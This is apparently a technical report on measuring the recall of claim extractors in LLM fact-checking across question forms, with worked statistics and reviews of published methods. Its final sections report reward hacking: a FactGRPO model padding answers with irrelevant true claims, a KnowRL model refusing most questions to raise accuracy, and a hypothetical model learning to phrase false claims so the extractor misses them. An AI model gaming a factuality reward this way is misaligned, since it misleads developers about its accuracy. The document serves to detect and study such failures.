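The analogy is weak in several places. Answers are usually shorter and tidier than consultations, and their claims follow their wording closely, which should make gaps easier to find. The omissions that were hardest to detect in the notes were facts that the researchers had removed from one place but left in full in another. The rule about critical facts caught none of those 57 cases. This hardly matters for claims, because a claim that an answer makes twice needs to be listed only once.

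A good medical note leaves out minor details, so the judge must identify the critical facts. A claim list, however, should include everything that fits the definition of a claim, so any gap counts as a miss. Averaging the separate verdicts gives a developer what they need to measure recall over many answers, though it is a poor way to flag a single note.

The most serious difficulty with both tasks is that asking about each fact separately requires a list of facts, and making that list from a model's answer is claim extraction. The checker can therefore miss the same claims as the extractor, like the judges in the previous section, so presupposed claims such as the bridge's reopening are worth planting in the answers used to test it.

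## Testing recall across different ways of asking the same question

The way a user asks a question often determines whether the answer states a fact outright, assumes it or reduces it to one word. Recall measured on one form of question, such as essay requests, may therefore not hold for another. No published study seems to have measured extractor recall on the same facts across question forms. Developers can run this test themselves, as long as they separate claims the extractor missed from facts the model never mentioned.

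### One fact in six forms

Suppose users ask about the reopening of the Harlow Bridge. The table shows six question forms and how an answer might word the fact in each case:

| Question form | Question | Wording in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | When did the Harlow Bridge reopen? | The Harlow Bridge reopened in 1958. |
| Yes/no question | Did the Harlow Bridge reopen in 1958? | Yes. |
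| Essay request | Write a short history of the Harlow Bridge. | After it reopened in 1958, ferry traffic stopped. |
| List request | List the main dates in the bridge's history. | 1958: reopening |
| Follow-up turn | And when did it reopen? (after an answer saying that it closed in 1956) | Two years later. |
| Built-in assumption | Why did ferry traffic stop after the Harlow Bridge reopened in 1958? | The ferry company went bankrupt. |

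The direct question produces a full sentence about the reopening, which is the easiest case for an extractor. The essay puts the same fact in a clause that takes it for granted. The list item has no verb and doesn't name the bridge. The follow-up answer doesn't contain the year, so an extractor needs the earlier answer about the closure to work out 1958. The last answer doesn't mention the bridge, but it accepts the question's assumption that the bridge reopened in 1958.

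Claimify is designed for a single question and answer, not a conversation. It can attach context to each sentence, such as the headings above it, and a developer could probably use this to include earlier turns.

Some evidence suggests that facts are harder to extract from lists than from prose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, extracted facts from Wikipedia articles to create training data for language models. Their extractor uses separate prompts for prose, lists, tables and text with many numbers. In 500 articles they checked, it found 87.6% of all facts and 82.4% of those in lists and tables. A simpler extractor that ignored the page's structure found only 48.7% of the facts in lists and tables. If the 500 articles have the same mix of facts as the full collection, the first extractor found about 92% of the facts outside lists and tables. Wikipedia tables are probably harder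 to read than a chatbot's bullet points, so the gap may be smaller for model answers.

Other published recall figures cover a single form or a mixture. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write expert reports, checks its extractor's recall against 728 claims that people listed in two reports. Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on Copilot answers to many types of question, but they give one recall figure for all of them, which also happens to be 87.6%. They also excluded fragments that aren't full statements, and many list items and short answers take that form.

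### What a bare "Yes" asserts

Elliptical answers, such as "Yes" and "Two years later", leave out words that the listener can recover from the conversation. The claim that "Yes" makes therefore depends on the question. In reply to "Did the Harlow Bridge reopen in 1958?", it means that the bridge reopened that year.

An extractor that receives only the answer "Yes" has nothing to list, so its recall on the answer's one claim is zero. If the bridge actually reopened in 1961, the answer is false, but a pipeline that treats an empty list as free of errors will pass it. The omission is harder to notice in a longer answer such as "Yes, and ferry traffic stopped the same year", where the extractor may list the end of ferry traffic but leave out the reopening.

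The obvious remedy is to give the extractor the question. VERISCORE does this, and so does *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, whose extractor receives the question and up to two sentences on either side of the one it is processing. But Metropolitansky and Larson had to add the question to the prompts of SAFE and DnD before comparing them with Claimify, so the recall figures they report for SAFE and DnD are for edited versions of those methods. The change may have made little difference for Copilot's long answers, but it would make a large difference for one-word answers.

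The prompt also has to tell the model how to use the question, and Claimify's prompts are inconsistent about this. The selection prompt treats "John" as verifiable if the sentence before it is "Who is the CEO of Company X?", but the disambiguation prompt forbids adding anything that assumes the sentence is connected to the question. A model that followed this rule strictly couldn't turn "Yes" into a claim about the bridge, even though the last prompt requires claims that make sense without the question.

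TriQua's prompt has a clearer rule. Liu and colleagues tell the model not to extract claims from the question, but if the text is a short phrase that can't express a fact by itself, such as a name or a place, the model may combine it with the question to form a claim. "Yes" would presumably qualify, but "Yes, and ferry traffic stopped the same year" might not, because part of it is a complete statement. TriQua can run with or without the question, but Liu and colleagues don't compare the recall of the two versions.

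Supplying the question creates a new risk that the extractor will list something only the question stated. For example, the answer "The records disagree" doesn't claim that the bridge reopened in 1958, even if the question mentions it. A test should include some answers in which the model declines to answer or rejects what the question assumes.

### Questions with a built-in assumption

A question might ask why the ferries stopped while wrongly assuming that the bridge reopened in 1958. A careful answer corrects the date. If an answer only explains why the ferries stopped, the error goes uncorrected, yet the claims extracted from that answer may include nothing false.

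Models often fail to challenge false assumptions in a prompt. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions and requests. They worded each claim at five levels of assumption, from a neutral question to a demand for an evidence-based article supporting the claim. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims when averaged over the levels, and 37–70% at the most demanding level. The models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

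A language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, but its verdicts don't show whether the response repeated the claim or only accepted it without stating it. This matters for extraction because the extractor has a chance to list the claim each time the response states it. An article written on demand will probably repeat the false claim, perhaps several times, while a short answer to a "why" question may not repeat it at all.

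An assumption in the question that the answer accepts can reasonably count as something the answer conveys, because the reader comes away with the same belief whether the answer states it or only accepts it. But an extractor that lists only what the answer entails by itself correctly leaves it out. A pipeline could instead list the question's assumptions in a separate step and check whether the answer accepts or rejects each one.

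*If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) similarly splits claims into questions. For "San Jose is the biggest city in Texas", one question is whether San Jose is in Texas and another is whether it is the biggest city there. A language model judged that the generated questions covered about 89% of the smaller claims in a reference set. A step that listed a question's assumptions would probably miss some too.

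### A paired test with three outcomes

A paired test asks for the same facts in every form, so that differences in recall don't simply reflect different subject matter. It has five steps:

1. Choose a set of target facts, such as the year in which the Harlow Bridge reopened.
2. Write questions that ask for each fact in each form, and collect the model's answers.
3. Have people read each answer together with its question and mark whether it states the target fact. They should do this before they see any list of claims.
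4. Run the extractor on the same answers, with the inputs it would have in normal use.
5. Check whether the list includes each stated fact, along with the detail that the question asked for.

Each target fact then has one of three outcomes in each form: not stated, stated and extracted, or stated and missed. Recall leaves out the facts that the answer didn't state:

recall for a form = stated and extracted / (stated and extracted + stated and missed)

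If the extractor lists a fact that the answer didn't state, it has made an entailment error, which is worth recording but doesn't count towards recall.

An answer should count as stating the target fact even if the value it gives is wrong. If an answer wrongly says that the bridge reopened in 1961, the extractor should list that claim so that the verifier can reject it. Recording whether each stated value is correct lets the developer calculate false-claim recall for each form, if there are enough errors.

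Annotators can use a separate label for answers that accept a question's assumption without repeating it, so that the developer can report recall with and without these cases. When the answer to a yes/no question such as "Did the bridge reopen in 1961?" is "No", the claim to extract is that the bridge did not reopen in 1961, because the answer doesn't give another year.

Rewriting a question can change what it asks. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions in four formats, with three paraphrases of each. Language models wrote and reviewed the versions, and people then checked a sample, judging that 97.8% kept the original meaning but only 91.7% kept the original answer. At that rate, about one question in twelve would no longer ask for the target fact, so people should check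 the questions before the test begins.

Like seeding, this test doesn't need a complete list of the claims in each answer. But it measures recall only on the target facts, and an extractor may do worse on the incidental details around them.

Suppose a developer tests 100 facts with a direct question and an essay request, and gets these results:

| | Direct question | Essay request |
|---|---|---|
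| Not stated | 2 | 30 |
| Stated and extracted | 96 | 56 |
| Stated and missed | 2 | 14 |
| Recall | 96/98 = 0.98 | 56/70 = 0.80 |

Dividing by all 100 facts would give the extractor a recall of 0.96 on direct questions and 0.56 on essays. Most of this 40-point gap arises because the model leaves 28 more facts out of the essays than out of the direct answers. The other 12 points arise because the extractor misses 12 more of the stated facts in the essays. There are good reasons to leave facts out of an essay, and no extractor could have found the 30 facts that the essays omitted.

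The gap in recall, 18 points, could still be slightly misleading, because the two figures cover different facts. Essays tend to include the best-known facts about a subject, and those may be easier to extract. A fairer comparison uses only the facts that both answers state. Suppose there are 69 of them:

| | Extracted from the essay | Missed in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the direct answer | 54 | 14 |
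| Missed in the direct answer | 1 | 0 |

On these 69 facts, recall is 68/69, or 99%, for direct questions and 55/69, or 80%, for essays. The extractor listed 54 of the facts both times, so only the 15 that it listed once help to show which form is harder. It missed 14 of those 15 in the essay. If the form made no difference, each of the 15 would be equally likely to be missed in either form, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 1,000 tests.

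### What SLAQ measured

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) introduced SLAQ, a benchmark with the same kind of paired design. SLAQ tests whether a model that answers a question correctly when it is asked alone also answers it correctly within a longer request. It measures the correctness of answers and doesn't run a claim extractor, so it provides no figure for extractor recall.

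SLAQ covers 600 topics from 15 Wikipedia categories, half of them from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long question that asks for the same five facts. On the Punic Wars, for example, one short question asks when the First Punic War took place. The long question asks for a discussion of that date, the length of the wars, the two powers involved, the famous Carthaginian general and what he crossed Italy with. The researchers checked every question and answer by hand and found errors in 77 of the 3,600 pairs.

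They tested 16 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with one to twelve billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short ones and 94.8% of the long ones. Most models answered between 30% and 50% of the questions correctly in either form, and nearly all did better on the short questions.

A fact counts as "aligned" if the model gets it right in both forms or wrong in both, even if the two wrong answers differ. For nearly every model, whatever its size, 73–78% of facts were aligned. So in roughly a quarter of cases, the model answered correctly in only one of the two forms.

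High alignment doesn't mean that the models were reliable. The researchers also calculated a signed score, which adds a point when both answers are right, subtracts one when both are wrong, and averages over all the facts. The scores ranged from −0.01 to −0.51. From the two measures we can work out how often a model was right both times:

share right in both forms = (alignment + signed score) / 2

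At 75% alignment, a signed score of −0.01 means that 37% of facts were right in both forms and 38% were wrong in both. A score of −0.51 means that only 12% were right in both and 63% were wrong in both.

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The researchers attribute this to the growing load of answering several questions at once. That is plausible, but the later facts may also have been harder, because the long question normally lists the facts in the order o3-mini wrote the short questions. Comparing the accuracy of the short answers by position, or shuffling the order of the facts, would separate the two explanations.

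The researchers also found that correct and incorrect facts came in streaks. After four correct facts in a row, accuracy on the next was 57%, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong ones, it fell from 45% to 24%. They call this momentum, although streaks would also appear if models knew more about some topics than others.

The researchers also compared which parts of the network contributed to the short and long answers in four small models. The overlap predicted with up to 78% accuracy whether the two answers would align. This suggests that at least some of the inconsistency arises while the model is writing, before any extractor is involved.

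SLAQ also shows why omitted facts need their own category. Its instructions for judging long answers give a fact a score of 0 if the answer doesn't address it, the same score as for a wrong answer. If someone ran an extractor on the long answers and counted how many of the correct facts it listed, even a perfect extractor would find 51.3% of the first facts and 30.1% of the fifth, and would seem to get worse towards the end of the answer.

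SLAQ's questions could still be useful for testing extraction if people marked each long answer again, separating missing facts from wrong ones. The developer should also add open essay requests, such as one for "a short history", that leave the choice of facts to the model, because SLAQ's long questions name all five facts and include an instruction to cover everything.

### Reporting results by form

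Average recall can hide a type of question on which the extractor misses many claims. If recall is 0.95 on direct questions, 0.90 on lists and 0.60 on yes/no questions, the average is 0.82. Yet even with a perfect verifier, the pipeline could catch only about 60% of the false claims in answers to yes/no questions, assuming that false claims are as easy to extract as true ones.

As with planted claims, the average also depends on the mix, so it would be much closer to 0.60 for a service whose users ask mostly yes/no questions. Developers should therefore report recall for every form, with the worst one beside the average. A promise that has to hold however people phrase their questions can rest only on the worst form. (A threshold calibrated on one form may not transfer to another either.)

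However, the worst result is partly due to chance. Suppose an extractor has a true recall of 0.90 in all six forms, and the developer tests each form with 50 stated facts. The lowest of the six measured figures will be about 0.84 on average, even though no form is harder than the others. The developer can correct for this by testing the lowest-scoring form again with new facts and reporting the second result.

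Running the extractor several times on the same saved answers shows how much its lists vary, which helps separate noise from the effect of the question form. If recall stays between 0.96 and 0.99 on direct questions and between 0.77 and 0.83 on essays over five runs, variation in the extractor can't explain the gap. But if recall on essays ranges from 0.70 to 0.97, a single run is weak evidence of a gap. Asking the model each question in several different wordings also shows whether the result depends on one phrasing.

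The multi-format question study described earlier counts a format as solved if the model answers at least two of the three paraphrases correctly. That rule is reasonable for testing what a model knows, but for extraction it would hide missed claims. An extractor that listed every fact in exactly two of three runs would score 100%, although its average recall was 67%. Averaging over the runs is therefore better for extraction.

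The same study reports the share of solvable questions that a model solves in every format. A similar figure would be useful for extraction: the share of facts stated in every form that the extractor also lists in every form. In the example with 100 facts, this share is 54 out of 69, or 78%.

Repeated runs don't provide as much evidence as their number suggests. If an extractor misses a fact because of how the answer phrases it, it will probably miss that fact again in the next run. Five runs on 70 stated facts give 350 results, but they aren't 350 independent checks. A rough correction is:

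effective number of checks = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of stated facts, m is the number of runs for each, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same fact. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree. The table shows how it affects a 95% confidence interval around a recall of 0.80:

| Correlation between runs | Effective checks | Confidence interval |
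|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 117 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 1 | 70 | 0.71 to 0.89 |

The developer can compute an interval for recall without estimating ρ. A computer draws 100 facts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers and runs for each fact together. It recalculates recall, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same draws can give an interval for the difference in recall between two forms. If one essay covers several target facts, as in SLAQ's long answers, the computer should draw whole topics instead, because misses can cluster within an answer. For the same reason, DEER's recall check is weak evidence of how recall varies between reports, since its 728 claims come from only two reports.

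Differences in recall can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models' answers contain the same number of false claims, but one model answers in full sentences and the other in terse lists. If the extractor finds fewer of the claims in the lists, the second model will seem to make fewer errors.

A similar problem occurs in ordinary benchmarks, where a simple program reads the final answer out of each response. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) found that reading one model's answers more often than another's shifted the results far more than other changes to the program's rules did. The paper therefore rejects a comparison if the program can read fewer than half of either model's answers, or if the two rates differ by more than 20 percentage points. The essay and direct questions in the example, with recalls of 0.80 and 0.98, would just pass a 20-point limit, but a developer comparing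 their error rates would still need to correct for the difference in recall.

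## Ways to raise recall and what they cost

A developer whose extractor misses too many claims can loosen its instructions, run it more than once, check its list against the answer, or train a better one. Each remedy adds work, and several also add items to the list that don't need checking.

### Looser rules and repeated runs

The simplest change is to make it easier for a sentence to get through. Claimify keeps a sentence if at least two of three runs find something verifiable in it, and a developer could lower that to one. Suppose each run independently accepts 80% of the sentences that contain a claim and 20% of those that don't:

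| Rule | Sentences with a claim that pass | Sentences without a claim that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three runs | 90% | 10% |
| One of three runs | 99% | 49% |

Recall improves by about ten points, but almost half of the sentences with nothing to check now get through too.

Prompts that ask for every fact don't always improve coverage. In the blind comparison for *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, annotators found FActScore's lists about as complete as VERISCORE's. But nearly all of FActScore's lists contained overlapping claims, and some claims were trivial, such as one stating that 12 February 2025 is a date.

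Another option is to run the extractor several times and keep every claim that any run lists. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) tests this on a related task, picking out important items from emails, meetings and chats. A union contains everything that any run found, so no other way of merging the runs can have higher recall. A language model asked to merge them tended to drop correct items that only one run had found. A prompt that favoured recall helped, but the merged list still didn't beat the plain union. The union was easy to form because the items had ID numbers. Claims don't have them, so a union of claim lists contains the same claim in several wordings.

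It is unclear how much a second run of the same extractor would add. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored the same responses twice with VERISCORE and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. The two runs may still have agreed on most claims. With 25 claims per response, the lists would match only 47% of the time even if each claim independently came out the same in 97% of cases. Some differences may also be only in wording.

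Running two different extractors should raise recall more than running one extractor twice. In the capture-recapture example, extractor A listed 40 of the 55 claims, and A and B together listed 44, so adding B raised recall from 73% to 80%. The 11 claims still missing include the ten that neither extractor's prompt allowed, which no number of further runs would find.

### A second pass over what the list left out

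A second pass can start from the parts of the answer that the list doesn't cover. *VeriFact*, the 2025 method for repairing SAFE's lists, does this in four steps:

1. A program finds words in the answer that appear in none of the extracted claims.
2. Three language models judge whether each of these passages expresses a missing relation of time, cause or condition.
3. A further prompt checks that no other claim on the list already covers it.
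4. A model writes a new claim for each gap that remains.

For the Harlow Bridge, the first step would find "engineer" and "1958". The second would probably discard "engineer", since a profession isn't one of the relations it looks for. A developer who wants every claim would have to widen the second step. The word comparison can also overlook a missing causal link, because the link may depend on a word such as "by" that already appears in another claim.

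The three models agreed poorly with human annotators when judging separately, with an average kappa of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When a gap was accepted if any of the three models reported it, they caught 85% of the missing facts that people had marked. The extra reports accepted this way do limited harm, since the model that writes the new claim can still produce a correct one. One model may be enough, since coverage of the human-written facts fell only from 87.1% to 85.4% when Qwen 2.5-32B judged alone.

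*CREDENCE* uses a narrower check. A program looks for names, places, dates and numbers that appear in the sentence but in none of the claims, then prompts the model once to restore them. This check would catch a missing "1958" but not a missing "engineer". On 100 compound sentences in the style of social media posts, the repair call raised the share of such details that Qwen3-8B kept from 96.8% to 99.9%, and the average time per sentence from 19.8 to 36.1 seconds. Using simple rules to fix what they could before calling the model gave the same result in 26.5 seconds.

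The benefit of repair depended heavily on the model and the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 12B already kept every detail without it, while Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, didn't improve. On 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, Qwen3-8B kept 99.7% without repair. A second pass is mostly extra work when the extractor already misses almost nothing, as in *VetScore*'s manual check.

What the second pass asks for also matters. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), which covers claim extraction from social media posts, reports that repeated rounds of self-refinement often led models to invent content or become wordy, and sometimes they returned the same claim. It is better to ask for a piece-by-piece check, like the one suggested earlier for judges. If the model must also explain why a piece with no extracted claim contains nothing to check, people can audit those explanations, which is much easier than searching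 for omissions unguided.

### Training an extractor for coverage

Whether training improves coverage depends on what it rewards. *Distill and Align* trains an eight-billion-parameter model on examples from a larger model, then with three rewards. These are based on correct formatting, whether the claims lead the verifier to the right verdict on the sentence, and a checklist that a judge applies to each claim.

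The checklist has no item for claims missing from the list, and the verdict reward only partly makes up for this. If a sentence contains one false claim and the extractor omits it, the verifier is likely to accept the rest and reach the wrong verdict, which lowers the extractor's reward. Omitting a claim from a true sentence does not lower the reward. *Distill and Align* reports that when the model was trained from scratch with only the formatting and verdict rewards, its lists for one set of ChatGPT answers shrank from 5.05 claims to as few as 3.40, and verdicts on those answers became less accurate. The lists may have shrunk because the model merged claims as well as dropping them, but a developer seeking recall would want to avoid both.

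Huang rewards coverage directly:

reward = α × completeness + β × correctness + γ × variety

Completeness is Huang's reverse-entailment score from earlier, and variety is the score for distinct claims. Correctness is the share of listed claims that the text entails, and it discourages invented claims. The weights α, β and γ are 1 by default. For the bridge, adding Finch's profession and the reopening date would raise both completeness and variety. Adding "The Harlow Bridge exists" wouldn't help, because the variety score groups a claim with any other claim that entails it. However, an entailment model produces the completeness score, so the extractor could learn to omit whatever that model overlooks.

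A developer could also ask the answering model to list its claims with its answer. The model might resolve its own pronouns easily, but nothing ensures that its list is complete. If training also rewarded the accuracy of the listed claims, the model could easily score well by omitting doubtful ones. Asking for an answer in short, single-fact sentences, much as Emmenegger and colleagues did in their conformal experiments, is safer. The text then serves as the list, though the prose is choppy.

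### Scoring sentences or words without a list

Some checkers need no claim list because they score each sentence, or even each word, directly. This can work as well as splitting sentences into claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested fact-checking models both ways and found that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on specialised models, and multiplied the cost by two to four. The paper recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

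A direct scorer scores every sentence, so no sentence is lost in extraction, but it can still miss a false claim within a sentence. It gives a single verdict on "After it reopened in 1958, ferry traffic stopped", and may accept the whole sentence because a newspaper confirms the part about the ferries, even if the year is wrong. Word-level scores can flag "1958", but they can't mark an error that isn't in any particular word, such as a misleading order of events. A bare "Yes" remains a problem unless the scorer also sees the question.

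Direct scorers also miss errors. Mulakkayala and colleagues' whole-answer detector missed about a fifth of the faulty answers. The detector in SHAM-Bench missed between 11% and 25% of the hallucinated passages, depending on how many labels were wrong. For these methods, a single detection rate replaces the product r × d, but the developer still has to measure it on answers whose errors people have marked.

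### Time, clutter and false alarms

Every extra claim needs its own search and verdict. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims. VERISCORE makes 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to verify them, a total of 60 calls that take about 100 seconds. If a second extraction run increased the number of claims by a tenth, the total would rise to about 79 calls.

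VeriFastScore runs a search for each sentence instead of each claim. It then gives the whole response and all the search results to a small model, which lists and judges the claims in a single call. This takes about 15 seconds per response and is 6.6 times as fast overall as VERISCORE. The model needed special training for this task. GPT-4o, given only a few examples, left out more than 70% of the claims on VERISCORE's list.

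VeriFastScore, the trained model, reproduced 86% of VERISCORE's claims, which Rajendhran and colleagues report as recall. That figure measures agreement with another extractor, and VERISCORE captured only 56.1% of the verifiable elements in the Copilot answers. If VeriFastScore found nothing that VERISCORE missed, its recall on those answers would be about 48%. Its recall may be higher, because 17% of its claims were not on VERISCORE's list and some of those could be real claims. The search step also loses evidence. For about 40% of claims, the sentence searches returned none of the pages that a search for the claim itself had found.

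Longer lists also raise more false alarms. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and the pipeline marks a sentence as false if any of its claims fails. A true sentence then has a 10% chance of being marked false if it is split into two claims, and a 43% chance if it is split into 11. Those claim counts are close to the averages in the *Distill and Align* comparison, where the method's trained extractor produced 2.4 claims per sentence and FActScore's prompt produced 10.8 from the same sentences. The trained extractor led to better verdicts.

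### Does finer splitting improve accuracy?

Some studies have found that decomposition improves fact-checking and others that it makes it worse, a conflict that Hu, Long and Wang (2024) set out to explain in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. *Distill and Align* reprints some of their results, given as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported answers. On ChatGPT answers, VERISCORE's prompt produced 6.7 claims per answer and scored 59.6%, while FActScore's produced 8.9 and scored 53.9%. On much longer answers from Microsoft's Copilot, VERISCORE's prompt produced 28 claims per answer and FActScore's 73, but both scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

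One later explanation is that different verifiers work best on claims of different sizes. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) built claims containing one, two, four or more facts and tested several verifiers on them. One verifier was most confident when a claim contained two facts. They then trained a small model to decide when to stop splitting claims, rewarding it when the verifier became more confident. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on average.

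That reward has no term for catching errors in long answers. In the *Distill and Align* tests, this method split whole Copilot answers into fewer than two pieces on average. It accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. The *Distill and Align* extractor caught 50% of the unsupported answers but accepted only 61% of the supported ones.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compares giving each smaller claim its own evidence with repeating the original claim's evidence. On one dataset, separate evidence raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 0.06, while repeated evidence made almost no difference. On another dataset, adding noisy smaller claims without matching evidence lowered the score by 0.07. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting claims about numbers into yes/no questions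 reduced accuracy, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues.

These studies measure whether splitting improves the final verdict, not whether it improves recall. A list of claims can include everything an answer states without splitting it into the smallest possible pieces. A developer trying to raise recall should therefore add the missing claims, keep related details together, and search for evidence on each claim separately.

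### Training language models on extracted-claim scores

The same scores can serve as rewards when developers train a model to be more factual. Amatya and colleagues tested five such methods, first in setups as close to the originals as they could build. They found that none fully reproduced its published results. The table gives one main result for each method, in percentage points:

| Method | Measure | Published change | Reproduced change |
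|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Supported claims in biographies, compared with standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FactAlign | Combined precision and recall at K = 100, after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted short questions | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims in biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH | Accuracy on questions the model is estimated to know | +1.2 | +0.3 |

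KnowRL's accuracy gain reproduced, but it is misleading. The model declined to answer 93% of 500 questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy rose from 2.0% (9 of 449) to 5.7% (2 of 35) only because it is calculated without the refused questions. FLAME's improvement in factuality partly reproduced, but its claim to preserve helpfulness did not.

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and compared the results on biographies, general factual requests and two sets of short questions. No method improved substantially on the original model. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on one measure for biographies, a statistically significant gain that disappeared when K was changed slightly. FAITH scored well on another measure because its biographies had shrunk to a few words.

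These results don't rule out the methods, because the researchers trained each one only once, on a small model, and often with less compute than the original work. FactGRPO received about a tenth of its published amount of training. FactAlign's released model did improve on its starting point by 2.7 points, even though retraining failed.

Choices in the scoring changed the results more than the training methods did. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points and moved FactGRPO from below the untrained model to above it. The same biographies from the untrained model scored 0.44 on the combined measure of precision and recall at K when K was 5, and 0.33 when K was 29. VERISCORE also counted repeated claims separately, such as one that a subject was "a community leader" and another that the same subject was "an community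 leader", and it accepted bare song titles as supported claims.

The researchers also audited 300 extracted claims, 50 from each of the five trained models and the untrained one. Two of them labelled the claims independently without seeing VERISCORE's verdicts. Both judged that 24 were not claims. They agreed on whether the claim was supported for 78% of the claims they had both labelled. Where they agreed, VERISCORE matched them 84% of the time. They confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held for all claims, the share of supported claims in the untrained model's biographies would be about 57%, rather than the measured 35%.

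The audit is good evidence that VERISCORE is too strict with the claims it extracts, but the audit covers only those claims, so it can't measure recall.

### True claims that don't answer the question

FactGRPO shows how a score based on listed claims can reward the wrong thing. The main part of its reward is:

S / (1 + T)

One part of the reward depends on S, the number of supported claims, and T, the number of listed claims. A true claim raises the reward even if it is irrelevant to the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This part of the reward came to 0.93, the value for 13 supported claims out of 13. The full reward also includes a relevance term, but that term is at most 0.1.

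Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developer intended. Their data clearly show that the reward rises with the number of irrelevant true claims, but give weaker evidence that training made the model produce more of them. Such claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the bottom of the 36–46% range for the methods that gave long answers. FactGRPO averaged 1.1 irrelevant supported claims per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. Longer training might have changed this, since the reward hardly rose during their short run.

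### False claims that the extractor misses

A second problem follows from the formula, although the study didn't test for it. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and one is false:

| What the model writes | Supported (S) | Listed (T) | S / (1 + T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims, in wording the extractor catches | 9 | 10 | 0.82 |
| The nine true claims only | 9 | 9 | 0.90 |
| All ten, with the false one in wording the extractor misses | 9 | 9 | 0.90 |

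The model gets the same reward whether it removes a false claim or words it so that the extractor misses it. If the extractor tends to miss presupposed claims, for example, training could gradually favour sentences that presuppose doubtful facts instead of stating them. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever wording gets a higher reward.

Missed claims and irrelevant claims need different fixes. The extractor listed the irrelevant claims about garden designers, and they were true, so higher recall would not have lowered the reward. A relevance check would have lowered it, but such a check can't penalize false claims that the extractor missed.

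A formatting error in KnowRL's released code removed an opening tag from the text that the factuality reward received, so the reward worked from incomplete lists of facts. The error cut the average number of extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 per response and left two fifths of responses with none, but training still ran. Repairing the tag restored the facts, but in some runs the model still learned to refuse almost every question, so the incomplete lists were not the main cause of that failure.

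Training may teach a model to word false claims in ways the extractor misses. A developer could test for this by measuring the extractor's recall of false claims on answers from before and after training. If the extractor caught 90% of the false claims before training and 70% afterwards, part of the apparent gain in factuality would come from the extractor missing more false claims. An easier first check would be to score both sets of answers with a different extractor that was not used in training.
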